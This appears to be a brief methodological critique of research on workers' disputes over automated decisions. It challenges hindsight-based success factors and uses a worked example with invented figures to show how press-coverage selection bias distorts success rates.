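General rules about what makes a dispute succeed need more evidence. Pi and colleagues argue that a strong coalition can't make up for the lack of an enforceable law. But in one of their own cases, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after more than 4,000 employees signed a petition, without a court order. They also identified the factors behind success after they knew how each dispute had turned out. A fairer test would rate new disputes on those factors at the start and check whether the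 ratings predicted the results.

The collection can't be used to estimate how often complaints succeed, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 10,000 workers dispute automated decisions in a year, and 100 of them have a lawyer or a union. Half of those 100 win. The press covers 40 of the 100, including 20 winners, and 10 of the other 9,900 workers, and those 10 all lose. A researcher who collects the 50 published disputes finds a success rate of 40%. The researcher would have the same 50 cases whether employers corrected 2% of the other 9,900 decisions, which would make the true rate about 2.5%, or corrected 60% of them after a phone call, which would make it about 60%.
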